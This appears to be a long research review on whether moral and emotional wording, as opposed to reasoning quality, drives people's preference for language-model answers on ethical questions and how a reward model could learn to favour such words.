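*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the original study, appeared in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, in November 2025. Its title claims that people thought GPT-4 morally superior because of its style. The abstract describes the design and findings of Aharoni and colleagues, but it doesn't name any features of style, a way of measuring them, or an experiment that changed them, so on its own it adds no evidence about moral words.

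In a review of research in this area, Liew and colleagues mention evidence that specialized language and "advanced psycholinguistic features" can lead people to see AI systems as morally superior. Psycholinguistic features are measurable properties of words and sentences, such as how common or how abstract a word is. Moral vocabulary is different from both. It includes ordinary words such as "wicked", and a text full of rare, technical words may contain none of it.

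Measuring the original passages could not establish that moral vocabulary acts as a surface cue. A researcher could count how many more moral words GPT-4 used than the student in each pair and correlate this with the strength of participants' preference. But with only ten pairs, the correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and a researcher who tried twenty features of style should expect about one to pass that test by chance. Even a real correlation wouldn't show whether participants were responding to the moral words or to the reasons.

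### Were the model's reasons better?

Participants may have preferred GPT-4 because it reasoned better. The students wrote a few sentences on each of ten acts, perhaps without much effort. In the robbery pair, GPT-4 gave a reason that the student didn't, though the two answers had nearly the same density of moral words. Aharoni and colleagues didn't have anyone score the reasons separately from the wording, so the ratings can't show how much the quality of the reasoning mattered.

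Kilov and colleagues provide some support for the idea that models reason well about ethics. They compared language models with people on five separately scored parts of moral reasoning. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, did significantly better than the human participants on four of the five, including weighing the morally relevant features of a case. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 beat the humans on the fifth, combining reasons into a clear conclusion. No model did significantly worse than humans on any part.

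Separate scores leave less room for polish to raise a mark, because a scorer deciding whether an answer identified a relevant fact can't easily give credit for elegant phrasing. But the scorer still reads the same prose, and might mistake a fluent sentence about a minor consideration for good weighing. Kilov and colleagues also studied different answers from different models, so their result makes better reasoning a plausible explanation of GPT-4's lead but doesn't confirm it.

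### Advice of equal length

Extra length is easier to rule out as an explanation for higher ratings. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT, using GPT-4, 50 questions from ten newspaper advice columns. About 400 people each read one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They chose ChatGPT's answer more often as the more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful one, and as the better one overall, but its answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' averaged 142.

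For a second survey, the researchers asked ChatGPT to stay within each columnist's word count. The average length of its answers fell to 143 words, and a new group of about 400 people still preferred them on all five questions, so length alone didn't explain the preference. The reported test statistics imply that about 73 percent thought the shorter ChatGPT answer was better overall, and about 69 percent thought it was more empathetic.

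The empathy result is a reason not to dismiss affect-laden words based on Aharoni and colleagues' study alone. Someone explaining why robbery is wrong has little reason to sound warm, but an advice columnist is writing to a person with a problem, so warm phrases might matter more in advice. But ChatGPT may also have seemed more empathetic because its advice dealt more closely with what the person was going through, which would be a merit of the advice itself. Howe and colleagues controlled length but not wording, so their surveys can't separate these explanations.

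### Advice in the columnist's style

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also tried to control the style. They used twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a writing sample. They chose only dilemmas published after the model's release, to reduce the chance that it had been trained on Appiah's answers.

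In a pilot study, 187 people judged the advice without knowing its source. They included 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, which was not a significant difference (95 percent confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). Others saw both pieces of advice side by side and had to choose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 57 percent of the time overall, with rates of 59.6 percent among the online participants, 55.5 percent among the experts and 51.3 percent among the business students. Only the online group's preference was significant on its own.

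The ratings and the choices are compatible because the confidence interval is consistent with a small advantage, which can be enough to change which of two pieces of advice people choose when they see them side by side. The choices are more relevant to reward models, which learn from choices. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 57 percent preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.28.

The lead was smaller in the main study, which had 642 participants. Those who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice 53.7 percent of the time, a gap of about 0.15, and rated it 0.11 points higher, again not a significant difference. Another group, who saw the same advice with its sources labeled, chose GPT-4's only 46.8 percent of the time. Since only the labels differed, they probably caused the seven-point drop. To isolate the effect of moral words in the same way, a study would need to change only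 those words.

GPT-4's lead over Appiah was much smaller than its lead over the columnists in Howe and colleagues' second survey. Writing in Appiah's style may have reduced GPT-4's advantage, if people had rated its answers highly partly because of its usual style. But a philosopher who specializes in ethics may also be harder to beat than the average advice columnist, and the two teams used different questions and participants. Neither team tested GPT-4 with and without a writing sample on the same dilemmas, which would have shown how much the style contributed.

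GPT-4 could imitate Appiah's tone and sentence rhythm perfectly and still use moral words such as "unjust" more often than he would. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and delivery of the advice together, and recommend that future studies separate the two.

One result of the main study suggests that abstract writing doesn't always help. Another group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI 27.4 percent of the time, far less often than the people who read the labeled advice. In four of the twenty dilemmas, however, the people who read the advice were less favorable to the AI than those who hadn't. The researchers noticed that these dilemmas were less emotional than the others (one was about moving unattended beach gear), and that Appiah gave clear directions while GPT-4's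 advice was more abstract. Readers may have disliked the abstract wording itself, or they may have disliked that GPT-4 didn't tell them what to do.

### Shorter and plainer answers

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) rewrote a model's answers. They first collected yes-or-no verdicts and short justifications on 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one. The "personal" dilemmas involved direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

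A new group of 230 participants each read roughly 46 answers. For every answer, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. The researchers averaged the two agreement responses, so a participant who accepted the verdict but rejected the justification scored 0.5. Participants knew that AI had written some of the answers, and they earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

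Before any rewriting, participants agreed more with the humans in scenarios without moral stakes, such as buying a computer, and more with the models in personal dilemmas, such as the bridge. There was no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas. A preference for moral words fits this pattern better than a general preference for polished writing. The models' answers were longer than the humans' and had fewer typos, so a preference for polish should have helped them in the scenarios without moral stakes too. A preference for moral words would help less there, since an answer about buying a computer needs few of them.

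Participants could also have preferred the AI answers because they agreed with the verdicts. Davinci-003 endorsed the harmful act in personal dilemmas less often than the human writers did, so a participant who thinks it wrong to push someone off a bridge would agree with davinci-003 more often, whatever words it used. The preference for AI in the personal dilemmas was significant for davinci-003 but not for davinci-002, which also supports this explanation.

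For the rewritten set, the researchers had davinci-003 revise davinci-002's justifications. They instructed it to keep the meaning, use simple language without abstract concepts, stay under 120 characters, add occasional spelling mistakes, and imitate the phrasing of three human examples. The model added too many mistakes, so they corrected some. The revised justifications then matched the human ones in length and number of typos.

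The rewriting made the AI answers harder to spot. Participants had identified the source correctly 64 percent of the time with davinci-002's original answers. With the rewritten ones, their accuracy fell in all three types of scenario, to below 60 percent in the personal dilemmas, although it stayed above chance. Participants also no longer tended to agree more with AI in the personal dilemmas. In the other scenarios, the difference in agreement between human and AI answers didn't change significantly.

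Garcia and colleagues infer from the result for the personal dilemmas that the acceptability of a moral judgment probably depends on its linguistic quality. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the significant test covered three sets of answers, including davinci-003's, which had the clearest lead, but only davinci-002's answers were rewritten. Those answers had no significant advantage before the rewriting.

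The instructions also changed too many things at once, so a drop in agreement could come from the mistakes, the simpler words or the shorter length. Shortening the answers may also have removed reasons. For example, one of davinci-002's answers, about killing a son to save the rest of the family, has more than 300 characters and claims that killing is never appropriate, that human life is inherently valuable, and that nobody should have to decide to sacrifice one life for others. A version such as "Killing your own child is never ok. Human life is valuable." would easily fit the limit but omit the third claim.

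Length and typos alone seem unlikely to have reduced agreement. In the original answers, both were linked to participants' guesses about the source, but neither was significantly linked to agreement. If the rewriting did reduce agreement, the plainer language or the missing reasons are more likely causes.

### "Murder" and "lives"

Garcia and colleagues also trained a program to predict agreement from the words in a justification, and then estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions. "Murder" predicted agreement, while "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement. This seems at first to be direct evidence that moral words make readers more likely to agree, because "murder" implies that a killing was wrong, whereas "deaths" is neutral.

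However, the words appear in different arguments. A writer who uses "murder" is usually rejecting the sacrifice, as in the claim that murdering innocent people is always wrong, while one who mentions saving lives is often defending it. Many participants opposed the sacrifices in the personal dilemmas, so they would tend to agree with the first writer and disagree with the second even if both used neutral words. To test the effect of the word itself, a researcher would have to replace "murder" with "killing" while keeping the answer's verdict and reasons the same.

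Wording could also influence agreement indirectly, by changing beliefs about the source. Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who wrote them. They also tended to take words like "appropriate" and "additionally" as signs of AI, so such words may have lowered agreement. Disliking an answer could also have made participants quicker to attribute it to AI. These effects matter less for reward models, because both answers in a preference pair usually come from language models, so a rater has no human answer to favor.

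### What the researchers held constant

| Study | What the researchers controlled | What still differed between human and AI answers | Result with sources hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | Grammar, and length in part | Reasons, wording, some length | GPT-4 ahead on 7 of 10 questions |
| Howe and colleagues, second survey | Average length | Reasons, wording | ChatGPT ahead on all 5 questions |
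| Meincke and colleagues | Style, through one writing sample | Reasons, some wording | Similar ratings; 57 and 53.7 percent of choices for GPT-4 |
| Garcia and colleagues, rewritten answers | Length, typos, simplicity of language | Reasons, verdicts, some wording | No significant difference in agreement in personal dilemmas |

In all four studies, the human and AI answers still differed in the reasons they gave, and none of the researchers varied the number of moral words on its own. They made small edits to both sets of answers, such as correcting grammar, but otherwise adjusted only the AI's answers, by limiting their length or changing their style. Nobody rewrote the students' or columnists' answers in the model's style to see whether their ratings would rise. If a student's explanation of the robbery were rated much higher after GPT-4 rephrased it without adding a reason, that would be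 far stronger evidence that wording affects ratings than GPT-4's lead over the original.

The models in these studies are also old. Garcia and colleagues point out that the quality of models' moral justifications has increased substantially since GPT-3.5, the family that includes both davinci models. Better reasoning makes it harder to attribute a newer model's lead over humans to its wording. But wording could still matter in training, where raters often compare two answers from the same model. Those answers may give nearly the same reasons, so even a weak preference for moral words could decide which one a rater chooses.

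## How moral and emotional words affect readers

Readers might think better of a text with more moral words for three main reasons. The words could catch a reader's attention, make the writer seem like a better person, or show that the writer shares the reader's values. A word that catches attention should do so for almost any reader, whereas a sign of the writer's values should make readers who share those values think better of the text and other readers think worse of it.

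Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, social media and political persuasion, so it bears only indirectly on how people rate ethical reasoning.

### Catching attention

In *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception*, Gantman and Van Bavel flashed strings of letters on a screen for 40 milliseconds each and asked 79 students whether each string was a word. The students recognized 63 percent of moral words, such as "evil" and "crime", and 58 percent of other words of similar length and frequency.

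The advantage may come from memory instead of perception. Firestone and Scholl (2015) had already argued this about similar results in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, where they found a similar advantage for words about fashion and transportation. Once people have seen a few words from one category, others from that category come to mind more easily, so the advantage could come from having several moral words on the same list. One could reply that words like "kill" and "just" have too little in common to work as a category.

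In either case, the effect appears only when people can barely see the words. Gantman and Van Bavel note that people recognize almost all of the words when they stay on the screen longer. A rater reading at normal speed also recognizes almost all of them.

Another task was more like scrolling through Twitter. As Scientific American's *Why Moral Emotions Go Viral Online* describes it, people watched a rapid stream of made-up tweets with various words as hashtags. Moral words such as "mercy", emotional words such as "weep", and words that were both, such as "spite", all captured more attention than neutral words such as "coast". *Attentional capture helps explain why moral and emotional content go viral*, the paper on these experiments, reports that how much the words excited people didn't fully explain the differences. The researchers also looked at nearly 50,000 political tweets and found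 that tweets containing words that captured more attention in the lab tended to get more retweets.

The link between attention and retweets may depend on which words the researchers studied. Some of the 120 words, such as "killed", were associated with many retweets and others, such as "theft", with few, apparently for reasons unrelated to attention. When a reanalysis accounted for these differences, most of the effect of attention disappeared.

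Even if moral words reliably attract attention, that wouldn't show that they affect ratings, since a rater can notice "wicked" at once and think it overwrought. Attention probably matters most when raters skim two long answers, because the phrases they notice will make up more of what they remember.

### Judging the writer

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one trait raises people's ratings of other traits. Someone who condemns cruelty may seem kind, and readers may then give that person's reasoning the benefit of the doubt.

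*Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence, from five experiments with 2,498 people. When partisans chose to share political messages with moral-emotional language, other people thought they identified more strongly with their party, but also thought they were less open-minded and less worthwhile for someone on the other side to talk to.

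That impression is mixed at best, because loyalty to a party is a virtue mainly to fellow members, and open-mindedness is close to what a rater of ethical reasoning should look for. On this evidence, a halo effect could lower a rating as easily as raise it. However, participants were judging people who shared partisan messages, not the writer of an answer about a family quarrel, so the word "dignity" in a piece of advice might still make its author seem thoughtful.

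### Signaling shared values

Readers might also welcome moral words as a sign that the writer is on their side. In Brady and Van Bavel's experiments, people who identified strongly with a party or held more extreme views were more likely to share moral-emotional messages, even after the researchers accounted for how strong people's attitudes were. But sharing didn't consistently increase when the researchers tried to make people's political identity temporarily more prominent, so it is unclear whether identity causes the preference.

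In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words using the first Moral Foundations Dictionary and the emotional word lists of LIWC, and called a word moral-emotional if it appeared in both, as "hate" does. They then estimated how the expected number of retweets changed with each additional moral, emotional or moral-emotional word, controlling for influences such as the author's number of followers.

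| Topic | Moral-emotional words | Purely moral words | Purely emotional words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Same-sex marriage | 1.17 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Climate change | 1.24 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

A ratio of 1.19 means 19 percent more expected retweets for each additional word, and a ratio below 1 means fewer. On average, each moral-emotional word went with 20 percent more retweets, a pattern Brady and colleagues named moral contagion. Purely moral words had a significant effect only in tweets about climate change, and it was small. The finding therefore applies to words that are both moral and emotional, and it gives little reason to think that moral vocabulary in general helps a message spread.

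To see who was retweeting, the researchers estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed. For gun control, the effect of moral-emotional words was about 20 percent stronger among users on the author's side than among opponents, a difference that was barely significant. For climate change it was 34 percent stronger, and for same-sex marriage there was no significant difference. This fits the shared-values explanation better than attention alone, since opponents should notice an eye-catching word too. But opponents may have noticed the words and not wanted to spread them.

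In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92 percent more retweets and each negative one with 13 percent fewer. In tweets about climate change, each negative word was associated with 31 percent more retweets, and positive words had no significant effect. Most people tweeting about same-sex marriage at the time supported it, while discussion of climate change was mostly about harm. Users seem to have shared tweets whose words matched the prevailing mood, a pattern that a general taste for strong language wouldn't explain.

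### Doubts about moral contagion

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced these results from the original data and applied the same method to six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in only two of them, with ratios of 1.15 for COVID-19 and 1.28 for the Mueller report. They were associated with fewer retweets for #MeToo (0.91) and had no significant effect in the other three. When Burton and colleagues added the original study's controls, the effect for COVID-19 disappeared.

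To test a deliberately absurd explanation, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. A higher count went with more retweets in four of the six sets, and in five of the six it predicted retweets better than the number of moral-emotional words did. Longer tweets tend to contain more of every letter and more moral words, so length may explain part of both results. A correlation in a large, noisy dataset can be statistically significant without explaining why people share tweets.

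Only two of the six replications succeeded, but the failures are less damaging than that count suggests. The three sets without a significant result were small, with between 3,778 and 8,233 tweets. For the smallest, about the Women's March, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 1.38, which easily includes the original 1.20. Another contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so the researchers couldn't compare them with tweets that nobody shared. The negative result for #MeToo is harder to dismiss because it comes from 151,035 tweets.

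Later work supports a smaller average effect. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original study on 849,266 messages, after registering their analysis plan, and found a ratio of 1.15. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, which gave a ratio of 1.12, with a confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.19. Registering a plan keeps researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but it doesn't show that a correlation is causal. Brady and Van Bavel's experiments are better evidence of causation, because including moral-emotional expressions in a message made people more willing to share it.

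*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a research note on work in progress, reports much larger ratios. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to detect moral content in the nine sets of tweets from the original study and from Burton and colleagues. Moral content was associated with more retweets in seven of the nine sets, and the highest ratio was 3.73, for gun control. Cheng and colleagues compare these ratios with much lower ones from dictionaries, but the comparison is uneven because some of the dictionary ratios are for purely moral words and others are for moral-emotional words.

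Better measurement is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPT-4.1-nano and the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 were about equally accurate (72 and 70 percent) on tweets that people had labeled as moral or not. However, a language model can respond to what a tweet means, so the ratios based on its labels may show that moral points spread regardless of wording. The dictionary results are much weaker, and they are more relevant to whether wording is a surface cue.

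### A retweet isn't a rating

People share messages they think are badly argued, perhaps to warn others, mock the author or show which side they are on. Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) argue in *The Psychology of Virality* that widely shared content is often not widely liked, so sharing is not a reliable sign of what people enjoy, let alone of what they think is well reasoned.

The usual explanation of moral contagion also depends on conditions that rating tasks lack. In *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel (2020) attribute it to people's motive to support their group, the attention that moral-emotional content attracts, and the design of social media platforms, which amplifies both. A rater who compares two answers in private has no followers and no social media feed. Moral-emotional words could still attract the rater's attention, and the rater might prefer answers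 that express their own values, but much of what drives retweets would be missing.

### More moral words, equal persuasion

Studies of persuasion are somewhat closer to ratings, because they measure how an argument affects its reader. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) reanalyzes an experiment at Anthropic in which people said how much they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. One of the 56 claims was that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. Arguments by the language model Claude 3 Opus changed people's minds about as much as arguments by humans did, but they were written differently.

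| Measure | Claude 3 Opus | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Moral words per argument | 12.09 | 9.91 |
| Reading difficulty (US school grade) | 13.26 | 12.16 |
| Variety of vocabulary (perplexity) | 111.39 | 102.69 |
| Sentiment (positive minus negative words) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The model's arguments contained 22 percent more moral words than the human ones. "Suffering" appeared 111 times in the model's arguments and 9 times in the human ones, and "dignity" appeared 60 times and 9 times, while the humans used "love" and "country" more often. These are raw counts of matches with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary. Such counts rise almost in proportion to text length, so the same gap could appear if the model's arguments were 22 percent longer.

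The samples also seem to be smaller than the response counts imply. Every individual word count in the paper is a multiple of three, and so are the numbers of responses (672 for the model and 522 for humans). This suggests that each argument is in the data three times, once for each reader. If so, there were 224 arguments by the model and 174 by humans, and the statistical tests exaggerate how certain the differences are.

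Positive and negative words cancel out in a sentiment score, so the arguments could have equal scores without being equally emotional. An argument that expresses both horror and hope can score the same as one that expresses no emotion.

The arguments with more moral words were only as persuasive as the others, which could mean that the words had no effect. Or the words may have made the arguments more persuasive while the harder prose made them less so. Carrasco-Farré mentions both possibilities and doesn't claim a causal effect. An experiment that changed the wording of each argument while keeping its content could test which is right.

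### Changing the emotion in an argument

In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness*, Yanran Chen and Steffen Eger ran an experiment of that kind on emotion, using the GPT-4o rewrites described earlier. They started with 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. The arguments in each pair took the same side on the same topic, but only one was emotional.

Five people judged which argument in each pair was more convincing. They also judged pairs in which GPT-4o had toned down the emotional argument, added emotion to the neutral one, or done both. Chen and Eger then checked whether the ranking of the pair had changed. They did not ask participants to compare an argument with its own rewritten version, because participants might then have applied their opinions about whether emotion belongs in an argument.

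The ranking stayed the same in 54 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. In the three sets from parliamentary debates, changes in favor of emotion were more common than changes against it, by 8 percentage points on average. In arguments from an online debate portal, each kind of change occurred in roughly 18 percent of cases. In a set of German arguments about topics such as health and finance, emotion hurt in 30 percent of cases and helped in 14 percent. Chen and Eger suggest that those topics call for factual evidence.

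An unchanged ranking doesn't prove that emotion had no effect. If one argument is far better than the other, a change in wording could make it somewhat less convincing and still leave it ranked first.

The direction of the changes is also hard to interpret, because it depends partly on which argument was ahead at the start. If the emotional argument starts out more convincing, the ranking can change only if that argument loses its lead after GPT-4o tones it down, which counts in favor of emotion. If it starts behind, any change in the ranking counts against emotion. People's judgments vary from one comparison to the next, so some rankings would change even if emotion had no effect. These changes would look like a benefit of emotion where the emotional arguments started ahead, and like a harm where they started behind. The differences between debates and other topics may therefore be partly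 due to the quality of the original arguments.

The experiment also grouped all emotions together. Chen and Eger cite Greschner and Klinger, who found that joy and pride made arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. Moral words that condemn someone tend to express anger, so their effect could easily differ from the average effect of all emotions.

### When moral language backfires

Moral wording can also put readers off. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a 2025 study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed an individual. When the issue was how institutions govern, this effect was weaker and sometimes reversed. Verified and institutional accounts also gained less from emotional language than ordinary users, which the study links to expectations about credibility. Readers may have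 similar expectations of a chatbot, since it is supposed to inform them and has no personal grievance.

*Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* covers 691,234 tweets by US politicians, television journalists and activists, and about 35.5 million replies. Tweets with more moralized language tended to receive more hate speech in reply. The cause is uncertain here too, because people moralize most about topics that already make others angry.

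People may react worst when the moral judgment is about them. Van der Lee, Ellemers and colleagues argue in *Threatened by the immoral, challenged by the incompetent* that telling group members they have behaved immorally can backfire, because they feel threatened instead of challenged to improve. This matters for answers to personal questions, because the user's own conduct is often in question. Paid raters usually read such answers as bystanders, so they may not mind a reproach that would annoy the user.

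Moral appeals also did poorly in a direct comparison with facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues told language models to persuade people on political issues and randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. One was to present plenty of facts and evidence, another was to connect the position to the audience's core moral values (moral reframing), and a third was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, and moral reframing did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive.

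This result is evidence against the idea that people respond so strongly to moral language that a model can persuade them with it instead of information. It doesn't show that adding a moral word to a factual answer makes the answer less persuasive, because reframing also changes an argument's reasons and leaves less time for evidence.

### Where to expect an effect

Suppose a student asks whether to report a friend who cheated on an exam. Two answers give the same reasons for reporting the friend, but one also calls the cheating "a shameful betrayal of every honest student". The phrase should help that answer most with raters who already favor reporting and see little other difference between the answers, because it is both moral and emotional and expresses their own view. A less emotional moral word, such as "obligation", should help less if ratings resemble retweets in this respect.

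Moral and emotional words should have little or no effect if one answer is clearly better reasoned, or if raters have to score the reasons one by one. Most rankings in Chen and Eger's experiment stayed the same when the emotional tone changed, and a large difference in quality should make rankings even less likely to change.

The effect should be negative for raters who sympathize with the friend, and for those who want an even-handed answer and take the phrase as a sign of a closed mind. It should also be negative if the question is mainly factual, such as what the university does to students who cheat. The reaction should be worst when the person asking is the one who cheated, especially if that person is also rating the answer.

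## How a reward model could learn to favor moral words

A reward model could learn to favor moral words in three ways. Raters may favor them, and a model that predicts ratings well will then favor them too. Raters may care only about the reasoning, but if well-reasoned answers also tend to contain more moral words, the reward model may learn to score the words because they are easier to detect. Or the base model, the language model that developers train on ratings to make the reward model, may already favor moral words.

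These three explanations are hard to tell apart from scores alone, but they predict different results. If the preference for moral words comes from raters, they should prefer the moralized landlord argument to the plain one when they see both. If the reward model uses the words only as a proxy for good reasoning, raters should be indifferent between the two versions, while the reward model should still favor the moralized one. If the preference comes from the base model, reward models built on different base models should differ in how strongly they favor moral words, even after training on the same ratings.

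### When raters favor the words

If raters favor moral words, a larger reward model or a bigger dataset would only reproduce their preference more precisely. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with raters, which would not reveal the error because the raters make it too.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that separate preferred answers from rejected ones in seven datasets of real ratings. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break these differences down into recurring features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept the descriptions that held up on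 new pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory or partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Unwillingness to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
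| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without critique | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability and eco-friendly options | −34 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Moral vocabulary isn't among the 20 features the researchers present as examples. The closest ones give little reason to expect that raters reward condemnation. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, raters preferred a neutral tone and disliked firm opinions, but they also disliked refusals to engage. The sort of answer they liked could easily include "dignity" but probably not "wicked". The large penalty for sustainability may mean that people dislike moral considerations they didn't ask for, though someone who wants a hotel recommendation could also find eco-friendly options irrelevant.

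These datasets could still contain a weak preference for moral words. The readable features account for only about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. A dataset also can't show a preference for a feature that hardly differs between the two answers. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM, whose answers came from 21 language models, varies a lot in style and tone. Community Alignment, whose answers came from one model told to express diverse values, varies more in topic and is fairly consistent in style. If its paired answers use about the same number of moral words, its ratings contain almost no information about whether people like those words.

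*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers expressed slightly more joy and love, and rejected ones slightly more anger, but that sentiment and politeness had only limited influence on their own. If the same holds for moral words, "compassion" may help an answer while "disgraceful" hurts it, so a study that counts all moral words together could find no effect.

Formatting may matter more than moral words. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on for two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model to fit a set of preferences. The add-on could change the model only by strengthening or weakening interpretable features. In the smaller version, it raised the share of active features that concern style, such as list formatting and punctuation, by 155 percent, and cut the share that concern ethics, safety and honesty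 by 44 percent. Switching off its changes to the style features raised its error in fitting the preferences from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off its changes to the ethics, safety and honesty features instead raised the error only to 2.63.

This evidence is indirect, because a reward model had ranked the answers and a feature for the topic of ethics isn't the same as moral vocabulary. The add-on also badly damaged the model's writing. Still, if the preferences had strongly rewarded moral language in general, we would expect the add-on to strengthen features related to ethics, not weaken them.

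### Do raters' choices express preferences?

Raters may have no settled opinion about which of two ethical answers is better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers often treat raters' arbitrary or improvised responses as stable values. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on people's ratings through a reward model.) One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

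In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts meant roughly the same thing in different words. The same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan that would do much the same.

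These figures don't quite show that raters respond to wording instead of meaning. People also give different ratings to identical text, as in the "Hello" case, so some of the 16.7 percent would probably remain if the wording hadn't changed at all. The two reactor prompts also differ slightly in content, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown. And three pairs of dangerous requests provide little evidence about the effect of words like "cruel" in an ethical argument.

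Random inconsistency in raters' choices wouldn't create a preference for moral words. Suppose that attentive raters choose the moralized version of an argument 60 percent of the time, and a better-reasoned argument over a worse one 80 percent of the time. These rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.41 and 1.39. If half of all choices were coin flips instead, the rates would fall to 55 and 65 percent, and the gaps to 0.20 and 0.62. Both gaps would shrink by about half, so the reward model would become less sensitive to both moral words and reasoning quality, with little change in their relative weight.

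Improvised judgments are more worrying. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. They classified 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated identical text inconsistently, and judged that 32 percent reflected improvised preferences and 57 percent reflected no real preference. When a rater compares two long answers with similar reasons, a phrase like "a shameful betrayal" could easily be what stands out. That would push many raters in the same direction, and averaging over more raters wouldn't remove the resulting bias.

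How a reward model scores moral words could also depend on which raters the developers keep. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the participants gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent participants changed the majority's verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. These differences would affect the scoring of moral words if people who see more harm also welcome stronger condemnation, which nobody has tested here.

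Raters may also disagree about what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who takes "the better answer" to mean the kinder one can correctly prefer an answer full of compassion, but the developer would be mistaken to treat that choice as a judgment about reasoning.

### When moral words stand in for good reasoning

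Now suppose that raters reward reasoning and nothing else. A reward model trained on their ratings can still learn to favor moral words. A simple linear model shows why:

score = a × words + b × quality + error

Here "words" is the density of moral words in an answer, and "quality" is the quality of its argument. The weights a and b are how much raters actually care about each, and the error is unrelated to words or quality. Suppose the reward model can detect words but not quality. The best it can do is predict the score from words alone, with a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of score and words (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of words (how much that density varies).

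Putting the formula for the score into that covariance splits it into two parts. One is a times the variance of words, and the other is b times the covariance of words and quality. The error drops out because it is unrelated to words. Dividing by the variance of words gives the weight that the reward model learns:

learned weight = a + b × (covariance of words and quality / variance of words)

Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. If raters don't care about moral words, a is 0. Let b be 1 and the ratio in parentheses be 0.3, which means that an answer with one more unit of moral words tends to have 0.3 more units of quality. The learned weight is then 0 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. If two answers are equally well reasoned, the reward model scores the one with one more unit of moral words 0.3 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it predicts that raters will prefer that answer 57 percent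 of the time, but they would split evenly.

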